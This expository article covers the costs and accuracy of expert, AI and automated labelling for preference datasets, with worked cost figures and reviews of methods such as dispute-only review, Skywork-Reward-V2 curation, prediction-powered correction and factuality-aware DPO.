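Having an expert check each pair in a set of 100,000 costs at least $3.75 million in pay, and much of that money is spent on pairs for which a cheaper label would be correct. A developer can save expert time by sending only some pairs to experts, or by using a small sample of expert labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Some researchers use no human labels and generate the pairs with software. All of these methods leave many labels in the dataset that no expert has checked, so someone still has to measure their accuracy.

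### Reviewing only the disputes

A developer that already has one label for every pair, perhaps from a crowdworker, can get a second from an AI judge and send experts only the pairs where the two labels differ. At nine minutes an answer and $125 an hour, expert review costs $37.50 a pair. If the labels differ on 20% of pairs, the total cost of expert review falls from $3.75 million to $0.75 million. Buying the first labels from generalists at $20 an hour would add $0.6 million.

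The experts never see the other 80,000 pairs. If 3% of those have the wrong label, 2.4% of the dataset stays wrong however good the experts are, and any mistakes the experts make come on top:

| Expert accuracy on disputed pairs | Wrong labels among the 20,000 disputed | Wrong labels among the 80,000 agreed | Accuracy of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2,400 | 97.6% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 2,400 | 96.6% |
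| 90% | 2,000 | 2,400 | 95.6% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 2,400 | 93.6% |

An error rate of 3% is plausible for pairs where the first label and the AI judge agree. If the first label is right 85% of the time, the AI judge is right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 21% of pairs, and 1.5% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If both also favor the same polished but false answer in about one more pair in 80, the error rate doubles to 3%.

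As in DeepFact's first audit round, shared mistakes like these never cause a dispute, so the experts don't see them.

### Auditing the pairs nobody disputed

To find shared mistakes, the developer needs experts to check a random sample of the agreed pairs. Suppose it draws 500 of the 80,000, mixes them with the disputed ones and hides the existing labels, so the experts can't tell which pairs are which. This costs $18,750, or 2.5% of the review budget. If 3% of the agreed pairs are wrong, the experts should find about 15 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would then run from about 1.7% to 4.9%, or roughly 1,400 to 3,900 wrong labels among the agreed pairs. Even a sample of 100 pairs would probably reveal at least one wrong label, since the chance of drawing none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

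The experts' own mistakes can inflate the result. If each expert gets 3% of pairs wrong, the audit will flag about 29 pairs instead of 15, and half of the flags will be false alarms. Sending the 29 pairs to a second expert costs about $1,100 and removes most of the false alarms. But neither expert will catch an error that people in their field generally make.

An audit can also show where the errors are. Suppose drug dosage pairs make up only 5% of the agreed pairs but have half of the wrong labels. Experts could check all 4,000 dosage pairs for $150,000 and correct 1,200 labels. Correcting the same number by checking agreed pairs at random would take 40,000 pairs and $1.5 million. Fifteen errors are too few to establish such a pattern, though, so the developer should draw a second sample from the suspect group before paying for a full check.

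### Choosing pairs by predicted benefit

Disagreement is only a rough guide to where experts help. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes routing each pair to a person or an AI judge according to how much a human label is likely to improve the result. A pair can be highly uncertain and still be a poor use of money, if the expert would struggle with it too. These invented figures show the difference:

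| Kind of pair | AI label wrong | Expert label wrong | Expert pay per pair | Errors removed per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed, easy to look up | 40% | 5% | $37.50 | 9.3 |
| Disputed, needs a long search | 45% | 35% | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| Agreed | 3% | 2% | $37.50 | 0.3 |

The second kind of pair has the most AI errors, but experts remove fewer errors per dollar there than among the agreed pairs. A developer might still send the second kind to experts if a mistake could injure someone. The developer would then be weighting each error by the harm it does.

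To predict the benefit, the developer needs a sample of pairs with both AI and expert labels, and a way to tell which label is right. If the developer treats the expert's label as the truth, the expert error rates in the second column become zero, and the router will send experts too many pairs that they can't judge. If the developer measures benefit by a reward model's score on a general benchmark, the router may favour pairs that improve how the model judges tone or safety rather than factual accuracy.

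### Fewer than 20 annotators and 40 million pairs

The largest published attempt to stretch human labels comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them with AI-written text, and used a small human-labelled set to decide which to trust:

1. Annotators label a "gold" set. They may use search engines and language models, and must use a search engine if the task involves checking facts.
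2. AI judges label a larger "silver" set, which the researchers use to train a reward model.
3. The researchers test the reward model on the gold set. For each pair it gets wrong, they fetch up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair it gets right with probability p, they fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a confident success brings in only one.
4. AI judges label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each judge answers several times, and the researchers combine the answers across judges.
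5. After eight rounds, software filters the remaining millions. One filter keeps a pair only if its original label agrees with a reward model trained on the gold set alone, and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, so the total cost was probably between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, which keeps the figure low.

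These prices can't be used to estimate the cost of an expert fact-check. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. If the slowest pairs cost $0.70, the pay was $8.40 an hour. Five minutes of an expert's time at $125 an hour costs about $10.

The human labels made a large difference to the result. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set left the reward model's average benchmark score almost unchanged. Curated pairs kept improving it. After eight rounds, the scores were:

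| Training labels | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, uncurated | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed and put back | 83.0 |

A smaller experiment varied what the annotators could use. The score started at 71.0 and rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 with AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI tools. The sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the first gain could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that paying annotators to look things up is worth much more than paying them only to read the answers.

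Liu and colleagues also had people judge random samples of the labels the final filter had kept and reversed, a check that developers who review only disputes tend to skip. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

An agreement rate of 86% means that people would reject about one in seven of the kept labels. Some of this disagreement reflects legitimate differences in taste rather than factual errors, because the pairs cover general quality as well as facts. A dataset with this level of agreement can evidently be good enough to train a leading reward model, but it falls well short of what a medical developer would want.

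The best evidence on factual accuracy comes from the factuality part of the RewardBench 2 test, where the reward model picked the accurate answer from four options 84.6% of the time. An earlier Skywork model of about the same size scored 69.9%. The improvement looks real, although two AI judges decided which answers in that part of the test were accurate.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few expert ones

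Prediction-powered estimation needs an AI label for every pair and an expert label for a random sample. The developer uses the sample to measure how far the AI labels are off on average, then adjusts for this across the whole dataset.

Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and finds the longer answer more accurate in 62% of them. Experts then label 1,000 pairs chosen at random. In this sample, the AI judge favours the longer answer in 61% of pairs and the experts do in 54%. The corrected estimate for the whole dataset is

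54% + (62% − 61%) = 55%

The bracket allows for luck in the draw, since the sample has slightly fewer pairs in which the AI judge favours the longer answer.

The AI labels help only if they usually match the experts'. If the two disagree on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the expert labels alone. Reaching 2.4 points without AI labels would take about 1,700 expert labels instead of 1,000. At 30% disagreement, the margin is 3.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the AI labels. The method therefore multiplies the bracket by a weight, λ, which the developer can lower when the AI judge is poor.

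Frankel and colleagues give the same formula for training a model, with losses in place of percentages:

loss = L(expert labels, sample) + λ · [L(AI labels, other pairs) − L(AI labels, sample)]

The model learns only from the experts when λ = 0 and makes full use of the AI labels when λ = 1. Any bias in those labels appears in both terms inside the bracket, so it cancels on average. If the AI judge rewards a confident tone and the experts don't, the model should still learn the experts' view, which a correction for random flips can't achieve.

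The cancellation requires the expert-labelled pairs and the rest to be independent random draws from the same population, and a sample made up of disputed pairs does not meet this condition. Suppose the AI judge is wrong on 40% of the 20,000 disputed pairs and 3% of the other 80,000. Its true error rate is 10.4%, but experts who see only the disputed pairs will estimate it at 40%, and the correction will be far too strong.

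A developer who has already paid for the dispute review can still use it alongside the 500 audited pairs. Each disputed pair counts once, and each audited pair counts 160 times because it represents 160 agreed pairs. This weighting satisfies the condition on average, but one expert mistake in the audit has as much influence as 160 labels. Letting experts skip pairs they find difficult also breaks the condition, though less obviously, because the sample then can't be used to measure how well the AI judge does on hard questions.

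ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, corrects only part of the bias when expert labels are scarce. In the earlier example, the best weight on the correction was 50% with 100 expert labels. Using that weight instead of full correction halves the expected squared error in each training update, from 0.01 to 0.005. With 1,000 expert labels, the best weight was 91%, and using it reduces the error only from 0.001 to 0.0009.

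All of this assumes the experts are right. If they share a mistaken belief, the method will "correct" accurate AI labels towards it. The largest experiments by Frankel and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from AI, and school mathematics problems, so neither tested whether experts can correct an AI judge on facts. The method also improves the overall training signal without changing individual labels, so anyone who wants to publish the dataset or use it as a test will still have the incorrect labels.

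Since so much depends on the sample, it makes sense to spend heavily on it. At 18 minutes a pair, having five experts judge each of 1,000 pairs would cost $187,500, which is 5% of the cost of having one expert judge each of the full 100,000.

### Building pairs without people

In 2023, Tian and colleagues created preference pairs without human labels. They had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, scored each biography for accuracy, and made a preference pair from every two biographies of the same person with different scores. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320.

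They tried two ways of scoring. One was an automated version of FActScore, with GPT-3.5 and a smaller model in place of the annotators. The other used no source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a language model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the most common group. This measures how consistently the model answers, so a popular misconception can score as well as a fact. As described, the score also doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the claim. If a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95. The method can still work on average, because a model probably writes more accurately about people who are well covered in its training data.

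The resulting model made false claims at a rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. But the researchers measured errors with the same FActScore procedure that produced one set of training labels. If the automated checker regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, training will encourage such claims and the evaluation won't count them as errors.

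#### Reversing labels that favour the less factual answer

A more recent method corrects existing preference labels. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to mark every answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer was marked not factual and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also added a penalty to the DPO loss for pairs with only one factual answer, so the model had to favour that answer by a much wider margin before the loss became small.

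In the Glover Teixeira pair, the label flips to favor the plain biography if GPT-4o-mini detects the false date. Otherwise, both answers count as factual and the wrong label stays. The label also stays if both answers contain errors, even if one has a single wrong date and the other has ten, which limits the method on long answers.

The table gives the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

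| Model | Ordinary DPO | Swapping only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping labels helped every model, but the penalty helped most of them more. (The penalty-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three published measures, which may be a copying error.) But a large penalty gives extra weight in training to the pairs where GPT-4o-mini found a difference, whether or not its verdict was correct.

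GPT-4o-mini therefore supplied both the training labels and the evaluation scores. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its scores with human annotations on a subset of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. This suggests that it ranks answers similarly to people, but a judge that scored every answer two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them and still miss many errors. The researchers also warn that the judge and the trained model may fail in the same ways.

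TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it has its own answer key and doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of its multiple-choice questions correctly before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after the new method. This gain is much smaller than a tenfold fall in errors.

#### Keeping only pairs on which the metrics agree

Another way to rely less on a single automatic checker is to use two and discard the cases where they disagree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this for summaries in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. A model wrote two similar summaries of each document, and two metrics scored them against the document, one for similarity of meaning and the other for whether the document implies the summary. The researchers kept a pair only if both metrics preferred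 the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

If two metrics agree on 70% of pairs, are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is right on about 82% of all pairs and on 95% of the pairs where they agree. But both metrics compare a summary with the same document, and both may reward copying its wording, so the 95% figure is probably too high.

The filter's results were mixed. Models trained with the filter scored higher on a third metric, AlignScore, than those trained without it in 11 of 16 comparisons and lower in five. Filtering raised the score of BART, a small model, from 78.5 to 86.6 on news summaries, but lowered GPT-J's from 95.6 to 93.7 on Reddit posts. No person checked the summaries' accuracy in these comparisons. When ChatGPT was used to compare overall quality, it usually chose summaries from models trained on human-written examples. Ye and colleagues found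 that their own models reduced the risk of inconsistency by leaving out details, a known drawback of rewarding accuracy alone.

Discarding disagreements also leaves only the pairs that are easy for automatic checkers. The model might have learned most from expert labels on the discarded pairs.

#### Two AI judges and an answer key

The same filter can shape the tests that developers use to choose a reward model. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected answers from many models, some of which they had told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers built test items with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each item. The researchers discarded the items on which the two judges disagreed, which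 was about 30% of them. (Another passage in the paper has both models judging each answer separately.)

Malik and colleagues only spot-checked the remaining 475 items. They checked every safety item by hand, and did the same for mathematics because they considered even the best language models unreliable there. They checked factual items less thoroughly, even though GPT-4o and Claude could easily have learned the same false claim from the same web pages.

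Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the factuality items. Some of these disagreements are surely its own mistakes, but in others it may have found an error that both judges missed, and the score treats both cases the same. Experts could recheck the 116 or so disputed items for about $8,700, assuming four answers per item and nine minutes per answer. Rechecking a random 100 of the remaining items would cost another $7,500 and show how often all three models are wrong together.
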